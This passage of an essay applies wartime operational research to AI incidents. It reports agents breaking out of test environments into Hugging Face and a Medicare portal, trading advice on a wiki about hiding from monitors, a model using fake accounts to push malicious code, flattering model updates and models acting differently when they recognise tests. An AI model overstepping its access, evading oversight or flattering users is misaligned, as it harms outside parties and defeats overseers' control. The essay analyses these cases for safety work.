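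| Return to the previous model | About a day for a very large service | Users lose the new model's improvements and get back the old one's faults |
| Require human approval for some actions | Days, if reviewers need training | Work slows down, and people may approve requests without reading them |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | The new model may have faults that the old one lacked |

Quick changes can have large effects. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would attack computer infrastructure during the same type of security exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI designed the test after the incident and around one set of exercises,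 so the reduction may be much smaller elsewhere. Even so, few changes to a model's training could be expected to achieve as much within hours.

Operators can also change the tasks they give an agent. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that set of exercises. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another while they were misbehaving. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Withdrawing the unsolved tasks might have prevented much of the misbehavior, but the test could then no longer have measured the highest levels of skill. The misbehavior might also have shifted to the next hardest tasks, so an operator would have to check for that.

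### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and feedback for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

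The episode lasted about five days, which is short compared with later incidents. It still exposed many people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Staff could restore the old model without knowing the cause, and they continued to diagnose the problem after the rollback.

Before the release, expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released the update on the basis of these favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

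The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks this weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Both the training and the trial were therefore biased towards agreeable answers. If OpenAI had tested the rollback by the same measures, the old model might have scored worse than the new one.

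Morse and Kimball distrusted expert opinion, but here the expert testers noticed something that the measurements missed. A sensible response would have been to ask the testers what felt wrong, write a test for it and delay the release by a few days. It is harder to say whether their unease alone should have blocked the update, because OpenAI does not report how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt uneasy about every update, blocking updates on that basis would stop every release.

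OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early and announce even small changes. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the company's first statement thin, likened the fuller account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The new procedures are plausible, but judging them requires knowing how many bad updates they stop and how many good ones they delay, and the account came too soon to include either number.

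### A repair that lasted less than a day

The incidents of 2026 involved models that OpenAI was still training or testing, so no customer was using them. OpenAI reported these dates for the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal server, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
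| Late May | An internal team notices both kinds of activity |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the server, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the server, and agents regain both the message board and internet access |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has suffered an attack |
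| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Someone at OpenAI detected the problem within about two weeks of the first message, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The longest delay, almost six weeks, was therefore between the first detection and the first response. A better monitor would have shortened it only if its warnings had reached someone with the authority to act.

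The security team then fixed what it could see by closing a known weakness, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the server, which also erased the message board. The tests resumed, and according to OpenAI's dates, the agents were communicating again on the day the rebuild finished. (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* puts the second breakout two days after the clean-up.) The repair had removed one means of misbehaving, but the reasons for it remained. The agents still had tasks they could not solve and a strong tendency to keep trying, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning.

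Accounts differ on how OpenAI detected the second breakout. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Michael Dalton, one of the company's security engineers, told a conference that staff did not realise it had happened until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI wrote that its own alert detected the breakout on 19 July and that the connection with Hugging Face came the next day. Both accounts could be true, since the alert came three days after the disclosure, but it is unclear how long OpenAI would have taken to detect the breakout without that disclosure.

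OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the estimate favours the monitor because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of this type of behaviour.

OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly, required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing, and paused some training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company acknowledges significant costs and delays to its research. It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, 2026).

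According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Meta found a case like Anthropic's break-ins, and both companies traced the incidents to the same misconfiguration by a contractor, Irregular. Irregular has since corrected the mistake, so one repair may have protected several developers.

### The wiki and the Medicare portal

Other agents from OpenAI spent roughly two months exchanging messages on a little-visited German programming wiki (Fortune, 2026). They made more than 15,000 edits, some of which shared advice on cheating and hiding from human monitors. Moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June, but the public learned of the activity only in early September, from independent researchers called the Nightingale collective. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so the company might have heard about the activity much sooner through a well-advertised address for outside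 reports.

OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki activity already. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the activity similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and promised a framework for future disclosures. That reasoning may suit a researcher cataloguing types of failure, but the owner of an affected site needs to know about the particular case. Within days, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further sites that outsiders had found, including a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki where agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July.

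The breach of an Australian government portal has the best-documented delay after detection, because ministers had to table their correspondence in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

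OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. The team emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. By 24 September the breach was public, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reported the government's anger at the delay.

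Detection took up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, and the other 29 passed after OpenAI's security team had documented what happened. With Anthropic's false police tip, nearly all the delay came before the discovery. OpenAI could have saved most of a month, without new technology, by contacting the agency as soon as it identified the breach. Telephoning a named official would have saved a little more time. The agency needed to know quickly because others could have found the weakness, which was still in its portal.

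In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that new measures would prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI had also taken measures on 8 July, so Australians have reason to ask how it will check that the new ones work.

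### Staged releases and comparison groups

The usual way to test a change safely is to release it to a small share of users, look for problems and then extend it. Suppose the invented company gives its coding agent clearer instructions in 1% of its 2,000,000 monthly sessions. Over two weeks, that covers about 9,200 sessions, in which the company would normally confirm only one incident. The company can't tell from so few incidents whether the instructions prevent them, but it can detect a common side effect. If the instructions make the agent abandon one job in fifty, this will happen in over 180 sessions.

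The company can then apply the instructions to a random half of sessions. If the instructions halve the incident rate, the company should expect about 46 confirmed incidents in two weeks in the unchanged half and 23 in the other. A two-week test would have about an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95% confidence level, while a one-week test would have only about a 50% chance.

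Randomisation does not help if the company measures the wrong outcome, as the trial of the flattering update showed. It can also fail when the two groups influence each other. OpenAI's agents passed information between tests that were supposed to be separate, so agents without a new restriction could have helped those that had it. The restriction would then have looked less effective than it would be if every agent had it. To avoid this, an operator should randomise whole groups that cannot communicate with each other. For the coding agent, assigning teams would be better than assigning sessions, because programmers carry habits from one session to the next. Sessions assigned by team give less precise results than the same number assigned independently, so the trial would have to run for longer.

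### Judging a change from past records

Sometimes an operator has to change everything at once, for example to close a dangerous security hole. It can then use an interrupted time series, which compares the incident rate after the change with the rate that the earlier trend would have produced. A simple version is

rate in week t = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × (t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the week of the change, and A is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the old trend, c is the immediate jump in the rate, and d is the change in its slope. If c and d are both close to zero, the change probably did little.

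A before-and-after comparison can make a change look effective when incidents were already falling. Suppose confirmed incidents fall by 4 a week, from 128 to 100 per million sessions over eight weeks, and the company then changes the agent's permissions. Over the next eight weeks the average is 82, which is 28% lower than the earlier average of 114. The average would also have been 82 if the earlier trend had continued, so the drop is not evidence that the new permissions reduced incidents.

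Ranganathan and colleagues give a real comparison of this sort. After engineers changed how their service handled long requests, one customer's rate of timeout errors fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Two monthly figures cannot show an earlier trend, and the researchers chose this customer as an illustration. But the change probably worked, because the fall was nearly sixfold, other customers saw similar improvements, and the researchers checked that no other repair or expansion overlapped with it.

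A time series can be misleading if something else changes in the same week, as when Coastal Command changed its depth settings and its rules for attack together. A useful check is to track a second kind of incident that the change could not affect. If a company restricts file deletions and reports of leaked passwords also fall by half, its monitor may have stopped working properly.

Bad luck can also make a useless remedy look effective. Suppose the company has 200 teams that all run the same risk and average one confirmed incident each a month. In any month, chance alone will give about four of the teams at least four incidents. If the company sends those teams on a training course, their average will probably fall from about 4.2 incidents to 1 the next month, even if the course is worthless. The company can avoid this error by training a random half of the teams with bad months and comparing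 them with the other half.

### Looking for harm that has moved

A change can reduce the incidents an operator counts while increasing others. If the coding agent is stopped from deleting files, it may overwrite them instead. Suppose unauthorised deletions fall from 12 a month to 2, but damaging overwrites rise from 5 to 13. The company would report an 83% fall in deletions, although total incidents had fallen only from 17 to 15. The company should therefore choose a measure that covers both, such as files lost, before making the change.

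Harm can also move elsewhere. When the German wiki's moderators began deleting pages, one agent told others how to continue on a backup page. The number of messages on the original pages could therefore have fallen while the activity continued. Whether the deletions drove agents to other websites is less certain, because some of the activity there began before June. An operator that blocks one site should still search its logs for similar behaviour on others for some weeks afterwards, since the agents may need time to find an alternative.

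### Keeping records is not the same as learning

An organisation can record every incident and still repeat its mistakes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* proposes judging learning by results, such as whether the same failure recurs less often or becomes easier to resolve. None of the 22 language-model-based systems it examined had been tested this way.

The survey also warns that stored experience can do harm. A procedure that fixed last year's failure may be dangerous after engineers redesign the system, and a mistaken diagnosis in the records can later appear to support the same mistake. Each record should therefore include the version of the system, whether the repair worked and a date after which the record needs rechecking. By the survey's standard, OpenAI had not learned from what it observed in late May, because the observation did not change what the security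 team did in July.

Very few automated repair systems have good evidence that they work. Only two of the 22 could change a running service themselves, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in real use. The survey's best example is Narya, an older system that predicts cloud machine failures and acts to prevent them. Its developers could collect fifteen months of measured results because it chooses from a small set of limited actions.

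### Acting before the evidence is complete

Waiting for a proper trial also has a cost, since the incidents continue in the meantime. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of pausing for nothing. A pause is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If four alerts in five are false, p is 0.2, and the operator should pause the agent whenever the harm would be more than four times as bad as a needless pause. An agent that might be breaking into another company easily meets that condition, even if the alert is probably false, but one that might misplace a file does not if the pause would take an hour of someone's time.

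OpenAI now requires staff responding to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This moves the burden of proof from those who want to stop a test to those who want to continue it. The rule will work only if false alarms stay fairly rare, because staff who have repeatedly paused harmless tests will be tempted to dismiss the next alert after only a brief check.

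Restarting a system should require much better evidence than stopping it. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, it had only a few days of data and hadn't settled on a diagnosis, but it was returning to a model whose behaviour it already knew. In July, it resumed its tests on a rebuilt server that had not been shown to withstand the same agents. The security team was right to act quickly, and its repairs may all have been sensible, but OpenAI should not have treated them as sufficient before anyone had found out why the agents were misbehaving. A trial restart with a few closely watched agents could have revealed on the first day that the misbehaviour had recurred, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

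## Where does the comparison with wartime research fail?

Analysts at Coastal Command had thousands of similar flights to study, and they worked for officers who shared their goal and could change tactics within weeks. People who study AI incidents often lack some of these advantages. Wartime analysts had similar problems, so some of the differences matter less than they seem to, but others would leave an analyst with little to do.

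### Rare disasters and Heinrich's triangle

The AI disasters that people fear most would be rare or unprecedented, so analysts would not have a long series of similar events to compare. Large naval battles posed the same problem, and Morse and Kimball suggested studying parts of a large battle in detail. They thought that grand strategy would always be an art, but that analysis could improve it as physiology had improved medicine.

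For AI, this would mean studying precursors, smaller events that could be early steps towards a disaster. The idea has a long and disputed history in industrial safety. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion.

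Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his original records seem to be lost, and the conclusion managers drew from it is unreliable. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The refinery had a good record on ordinary injuries, and an independent panel later criticised BP for treating such records as evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Preventing falls and cut hands doesn't stop a tower from overfilling. But there was a real warning in the previous decade, when the vent stack involved in the explosion released flammable vapour several times.

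A minor event therefore helps predict a major one only if the same sequence of failures could cause both. Unauthorised folder deletions are a warning that the coding agent might one day delete a customer database, but they are almost no help in predicting whether someone will use a model to design a weapon. The unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May 2026 was a precursor of the Hugging Face breach, because agents were already working around the limits of their tests.

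Analysts can sometimes use minor events to estimate the number of serious ones. *A Failure of Intelligence* (Dyson, 2006) gives an example from RAF Bomber Command, where the physicist Freeman Dyson joined the operational research section in July 1943. Bombers were safer from German fighters if they flew in a dense stream, but crews tried to keep out of it because they feared collisions. Nobody could count the fatal collisions over Germany, since a single bomber breaking in half looked much like two bombers colliding. However, Dyson could count seven collisions that heavy bombers had survived. In training flights over England, there were three fatal collisions for every nonfatal one. He therefore estimated 21 fatal collisions over Germany, which would have destroyed 42 aircraft in about 60,000 sorties, a loss rate of 0.07% compared with about 5% from all causes.

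Dyson's precursor was good because fatal and non-fatal collisions begin in the same way. His estimate was still rough, because with seven events chance alone could make it wrong by a factor of two, and the ratio over Germany may have differed from the one over England. But even if the true figure had been ten times his estimate, collisions would have been a much smaller danger than fighters and anti-aircraft guns.

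The chance of a disaster that has never happened is harder to estimate. Suppose that in 10 million sessions an agent gains unauthorised internet access 1,000 times and tries to alter another organisation's system in 50 of them, but a network block stops it every time. By the rule of three, up to 6% of such attempts might succeed (3/50), or at most 3 successful attacks in 10 million sessions. The analyst could have calculated the same limit from the absence of successful attacks in 10 million sessions, without looking at the earlier steps. Dividing the path to disaster into steps is useful when it lets the analyst collect more evidence about the last step. If engineers make 1,000 similar attempts against an isolated copy of the block and all of them fail, the limit drops to 0.3% of attempts, or 3 successful attacks in 200 million sessions.

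The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used similar reasoning since 1979. When a fault occurs at a power station, its analysts calculate how likely further failures were to turn that fault into reactor core damage. They can do this because engineers know how a reactor's safety systems fit together. Analysts have no comparable plan of everything an AI agent might do. Studying precursors therefore works well for disasters that would follow a known path, but not for those whose first step nobody would recognise.

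### Models that developers replace within months

A study of one model may be out of date by the time analysts finish it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against presuming that evidence about one configuration still holds after a material change, and a new model is such a change.

Wartime findings could go out of date even faster. On 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of metal-coated paper, codenamed WINDOW, to confuse German radar. The British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%, compared with a usual loss rate of about 5%. Dyson reports that the Germans soon stopped trying to track individual bombers and sent their fighters into the bomber stream to find their own targets. By the fourth attack on Hamburg, nine days after the first, the loss rate was over 4%, and within a month it was back to 5%. WINDOW was still worth using, since it saved about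 180 men on the first night alone. A finding about an AI model can likewise be valuable even if it holds for only a few weeks, provided that analysts deliver it in days.

Findings about permissions should stay valid longer than findings about how a particular model behaves. An agent that cannot write to a database cannot delete it, whichever model the company installs, unless the new model finds a way round the restriction. Analysts can combine evidence from several models, using a method Dyson invented, to check whether a tactic keeps working.

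Dyson used it to study MONICA, a radar in a bomber's tail that squealed when another aircraft came up behind. Simply comparing losses with and without MONICA would have been misleading. Halifax bombers were more likely to carry it than the safer Lancasters, but they also flew the less dangerous operations. Dyson therefore divided the records by operation and type of aircraft. Within each group, he calculated how many aircraft with MONICA would have been lost if it made no difference, and compared this with the number actually lost. He then added up the differences.

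The table applies the method to the coding agent's confirmation prompt. The invented company has used three models in turn, and the prompt has become less common.

| Model | Sessions with prompt | Incidents with prompt | Sessions without | Incidents without | Incidents expected with prompt if it had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80,000 | 40 | 20,000 | 20 | 48 |
| Second | 50,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 20 | 15 |
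| Third | 20,000 | 2 | 80,000 | 16 | 3.6 |
| Total | 150,000 | 52 | 150,000 | 56 | 66.6 |

With each model, the incident rate was half as high when the prompt was on. The totals are close, 52 incidents with the prompt and 56 without, because sessions with the prompt mostly used the first model, which was the most dangerous. The method compares the 52 incidents with the 66.6 expected if the prompt had no effect, a difference of 14.6. For each model, the variance is roughly the total number of incidents multiplied by the share of sessions with the prompt and the share without it. The three variances add up to about 20, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5. The difference is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences between the jobs done with and without the prompt could still explain it, as in any study without random assignment.

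Dyson found that bombers with MONICA did slightly worse than expected, though the difference could easily have been chance, and concluded that the crews had been right to switch it off. That conclusion does not quite follow, because crews usually switched MONICA off over its false alarms, so he had measured the benefit of carrying the device rather than of listening to it. An analyst studying confirmation prompts would similarly need to know whether programmers read them.

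The rapid replacement of models is therefore mostly a reason to work quickly and to concentrate on tactics that do not depend on one model. It remains a serious obstacle to studying harms so rare that analysts need several years of data.

### Who can act on the findings?

Morse and Kimball thought home heating was a poor subject for operational research because control over it was fragmented, and AI has the same problem. Without an executive who could act, they wrote, the work became "an empty exercise". They expected research on telephones to go well because the network was under more or less unified control, but they doubted that competing car manufacturers would adopt changes to their designs.

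Like the telephone company, a large AI provider can make changes for all its customers at once, such as revising its standard instructions or withdrawing a faulty model. But it does not control whether a customer keeps backups or has staff check the agent's work, and it cannot make its competitors adopt the same precautions. If customers dislike a new confirmation prompt, some will move to a provider without one.

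Morse and Kimball were too pessimistic about cars, however. Manufacturers changed their designs after governments set safety rules, such as the American requirement for seat belts in new cars from 1968. Competition was less of an obstacle once every manufacturer had to make the same change. Morse and Kimball expected research on city planning to become possible once there was an adequate authority, and the same could happen with AI.

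Open-weight models are much harder to deal with because anyone can download their learned parameters and run them privately. The developer then cannot see how people use the model, change the instructions they give it or recall the copies. Companies that host such models can correct faults for their own customers, and the makers of popular software for running them can choose safer default settings. Neither can do much about a user who removes the safeguards on purpose. Analysts can, however, keep the exact model and rerun an incident years later.

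Divided control can also produce better tactics. Dyson describes how 617 Squadron, part of the unusually independent 5 Group, developed a new way to direct night attacks. A "master bomber" flew low over the target in a small, fast aircraft, marked it with flares and told the heavy bombers by radio where to aim. The group later made many accurate attacks with low losses. Thousands of firms using one AI model will also try many tactics, and if someone collects the results, analysts will have more to compare than if every firm followed the same instructions.

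The lack of a single authority is therefore hardly a problem when a developer uses its own agents, a moderate problem when its customers use them, and a nearly decisive one for privately run open-weight models.

### Systems that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model may mention it in its written reasoning, or researchers may detect it only in the model's internal activity.

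A 2026 incident has produced a disagreement of this kind. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. If the reason is better training, users should benefit too, but if the newer models were better at recognising the test, they might behave worse in real use.

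*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), examines Anthropic's figures for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated behaviour tests, a judge model found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected what it did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results. The problem may be spreading to monitoring in general. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than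 expected.

Wartime analysts also studied opponents who reacted to them, but when U-boat crews adapted to British radar, commanders could at least see from the falling sweep rate that something was wrong. Test recognition is more dangerous because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results improve and developers may relax. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, since training may have taught it to be more careful in situations that look like tests.

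Field data partly solve the problem of models recognising tests, because ordinary use usually involves no test. Morse and Kimball valued controlled trials but insisted that they could never replace figures from battle, since nobody could be sure how the enemy or their own forces would behave there. They also wanted trials to be realistic, so that the crew of an anti-aircraft gun, for example, would know no more about an approaching test plane than they would in combat. Reruns of real conversations follow the same principle, and seem to be much harder for models to recognise than conventional tests. Test recognition therefore undermines pre-release testing more than it undermines operational research. But field data would not help much if a model learned to conceal what it did in real use.

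The people who use a system adapt as well. Dyson's superior at Bomber Command, Reuben Smeed, later studied road deaths and found that a simple formula fitted many countries:

deaths per year = 0.0003 × (people)^(2/3) × (cars)^(1/3)

As Dyson explains, Smeed believed that people drive recklessly until deaths reach the highest level they will tolerate, and then take more care. If AI users behave the same way, they will respond to a safer agent by giving it riskier jobs, and incidents will not fall. Some of this probably happens, but Smeed was too fatalistic. Dyson wrote in 2006 that Smeed's formula for road deaths still held within a factor of two for almost all countries. For Britain that year, it gives nearly 15,000 deaths, but the actual number was about 3,200.

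### Whose losses count?

Almost everyone on the Allied side wanted fewer merchant ships to sink. People disagree much more about what an AI system should achieve, and it often benefits some people while harming others.

For example, suppose the invented company lets its coding agent edit websites without asking. Its programmers save 1,000 hours a month, while the owners of those sites spend 200 hours undoing unwanted changes. The policy saves 800 hours overall, but the site owners only lose time. An analyst who measured effectiveness by total hours would recommend the policy, while one who counted harm to outsiders would oppose it.

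Morse and Kimball knew that choosing a measure could be difficult even in civilian work. They asked whether a traffic system should be judged by its accidents, the amount of traffic it carries or a ratio of the two. When the best tactic depended on the measure, they wanted the report to set out the alternatives so that the executive could choose. Leaving the choice to the executive works less well for AI, because the executive may work for the company that benefits from the system. A company's analysts should at least count harm to outsiders separately, and a regulator may have to decide how much of that harm is acceptable.

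People did not always share the same aims in wartime either. Dyson recalls that the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 sickened some analysts, although most of the British public supported attacks on German cities. He asked an air force officer's wife who worked part-time in his section whether it was right to kill German babies, and she replied that they would be the soldiers of the next war. Better damage estimates could not have settled that disagreement.

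Some AI harms are also too diffuse to count as incidents. If many people gradually make slightly worse decisions because a chatbot flatters them, no log will contain an event that an analyst could investigate. Researchers would have to compare large groups of people, as epidemiologists do. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot raised the yearly risk of some serious harm from 1% to 1.1%. Among 10 million heavy users, 10,000 more people would be harmed each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a study would need about 160,000 people in each group, and the groups would have to be alike in other ways.

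Disagreement over aims is probably the hardest difference from wartime work to remove. Operational research can still reduce harms that nearly everyone opposes, such as deleted files and break-ins. But it cannot determine how much harm to one group is justified by benefits to another, and it is likely to miss harms that do not occur as separate events.

### Trials on people who have not agreed

The best way to find out whether a tactic works is to change it for some people and not for others. Wartime commanders could order such trials, but an AI company has no such authority over its customers. In 2014 researchers at Facebook and Cornell University reported that they had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether the users' moods changed. Many people objected that the researchers had not asked the users' permission.

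However, a company that changes its AI system for everyone at once is also experimenting on its users, and it learns less because it has no comparison group. If the company could introduce a clearer warning everywhere without asking, it would be odd to require consent for trying that warning in half of sessions. The case for consent is much stronger when a trial exposes people to a risk they would not otherwise face, for example by switching off a safeguard. The company could instead test such a change on informed volunteers or on an isolated copy of the system.

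Morse and Kimball treated deliberate changes to an operation as serious decisions that the most senior executive often had to make. They wanted each change to be as small as possible until analysts knew whether it helped or hurt. This is a sensible rule for AI too, but it protects people only if the executive cares about them.

Outsiders are harder to protect because nobody knows in advance who they will be. In the UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, the nine runs that went beyond the exercise affected people and organisations that had not agreed to take part. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as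 they ran and reassessed its test design, and it could resume most of its testing.

The pause was the right response, since a more realistic test does not justify putting strangers at risk. Requiring consent therefore rules out some informative experiments, so analysts will have to rely more on past records and simulations. Most trials of ordinary tactics, such as clearer instructions or narrower permissions, can still go ahead if the company tells users that it runs them.

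### When analysis failed during wartime

The best-known accounts of operational research come from people who did it. Morse and Kimball took most of their examples from their own group, and had strong reason to choose successes. Considering the bombing of German cities helps correct for that bias.

In March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, estimated what bombing German towns could achieve. He expected each bomber to drop about 40 tons of bombs during its service, and each ton to make 100 to 200 people homeless. At that rate, 10,000 bombers dropping half their bombs on Germany's 58 largest towns would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Those towns had 22 million inhabitants. Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, thought the estimate was about five times too high, and Blackett thought it was six times too high.

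The arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied several uncertain numbers, including how many bombers would be built and how many bombs would hit a town. Cherwell also assumed that losing their homes would break people's will to fight, which no calculation of damaged houses could establish. The government had already approved attacks on cities in February, so the estimate mainly helped defend an existing policy. A company can make the same mistake if it multiplies optimistic guesses about a safeguard to justify a release it has already decided on.

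Dyson saw the results of that policy from inside Bomber Command. Commanders told crews that they would be safer once they had survived their first few operations, which was good for morale when only about a quarter of crews completed a tour of 30. Dyson compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operations and found that experience made no difference. The Command never accepted this. Analysts also failed to infer from it that German fighters were flying underneath the bombers and firing upwards, where the crews could not see them, so skill was of little help. Most of the shot-down airmen who made their way back to Britain said they had never seen a fighter, but the analysts did not recognize what this meant until it was too late.

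Dyson and Smeed wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber, which would have let it fly 50 miles an hour faster with a crew of five instead of seven. But Basil Dickins, who led the section, never pressed the idea on the commander, Sir Arthur Harris. Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on pleasing Harris, while Blackett was a famous scientist who could threaten to resign.

The section did not challenge the larger strategy either. Between November 1943 and March 1944, Harris sent 16 heavy attacks against Berlin and lost 492 bombers. Dyson reports that cloud kept reconnaissance aircraft from photographing the results for weeks at a time, and that industrial production in the city kept rising. In a later interview, *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, he said that the Command needed somebody to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody ever did.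 Tizard and Blackett had questioned the estimates behind that strategy, but they did not work for Harris.

Dyson was recalling events from more than 60 years earlier, when he was a junior analyst. His proposal about the turrets might have worked less well than he believed, because German pilots could have changed their tactics against bombers with fewer guns. Even so, his account shows that placing analysts at a headquarters is not enough. The Command mostly kept them away from its squadrons, and they could not safely tell its leader what he did not want to hear. An AI company could easily repeat both faults, with analysts who improve the agent's permissions but never question whether the company should release the agent.

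The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement could measure progress, so American commanders relied heavily on counts of enemy dead. Officers' reputations depended partly on these counts, and many units inflated them or included dead civilians. Pentagon analysts also found that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore limit its own losses. Even an accurate count would not have shown that the Americans were winning. This was a failure of command more than of operational research, but it began with a number that was easy to collect and reward. An AI company that pays managers for reducing reported incidents may get fewer reports without any reduction in harm.

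### Where AI is easier to study

AI incidents can be much easier to study than wartime losses because more of the evidence can survive. Bomber Command learned little about how its aircraft were lost because most of the witnesses were dead or in prison camps. Only about 1% of the airmen shot down made their way back to Britain. When a coding agent destroys a folder, the log can preserve every command it ran, if the company stores the log where the agent cannot delete it.

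Analysts can also replay a failed session. Morse and Kimball's nearest substitute was an exercise, which took far more effort and required trained observers, cameras and enough people to calculate the results before the crews dispersed.

A change can also reach every copy of an AI system at once. The RAF needed months to fit a new radar to its patrol aircraft, and each squadron had to learn to use it. An AI provider can give a new instruction to a system with millions of users within hours, and the system needs no practice to follow it.

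A single fault can affect every copy of an AI agent at once. Suppose 1,000 human clerks each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious error on a given day. If their errors are independent, there will be about one a day, and ten in a day would be extremely rare. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an agent share a fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on any day and affects every copy when it does. The average is still one error a day, but the errors occur 1,000 at a time, about once every three years. An analyst who studied the agent for six months would probably see none. Staged releases help with faults that a new version introduces, but a fault triggered by an unusual event outside the company could still affect every copy on the same day.
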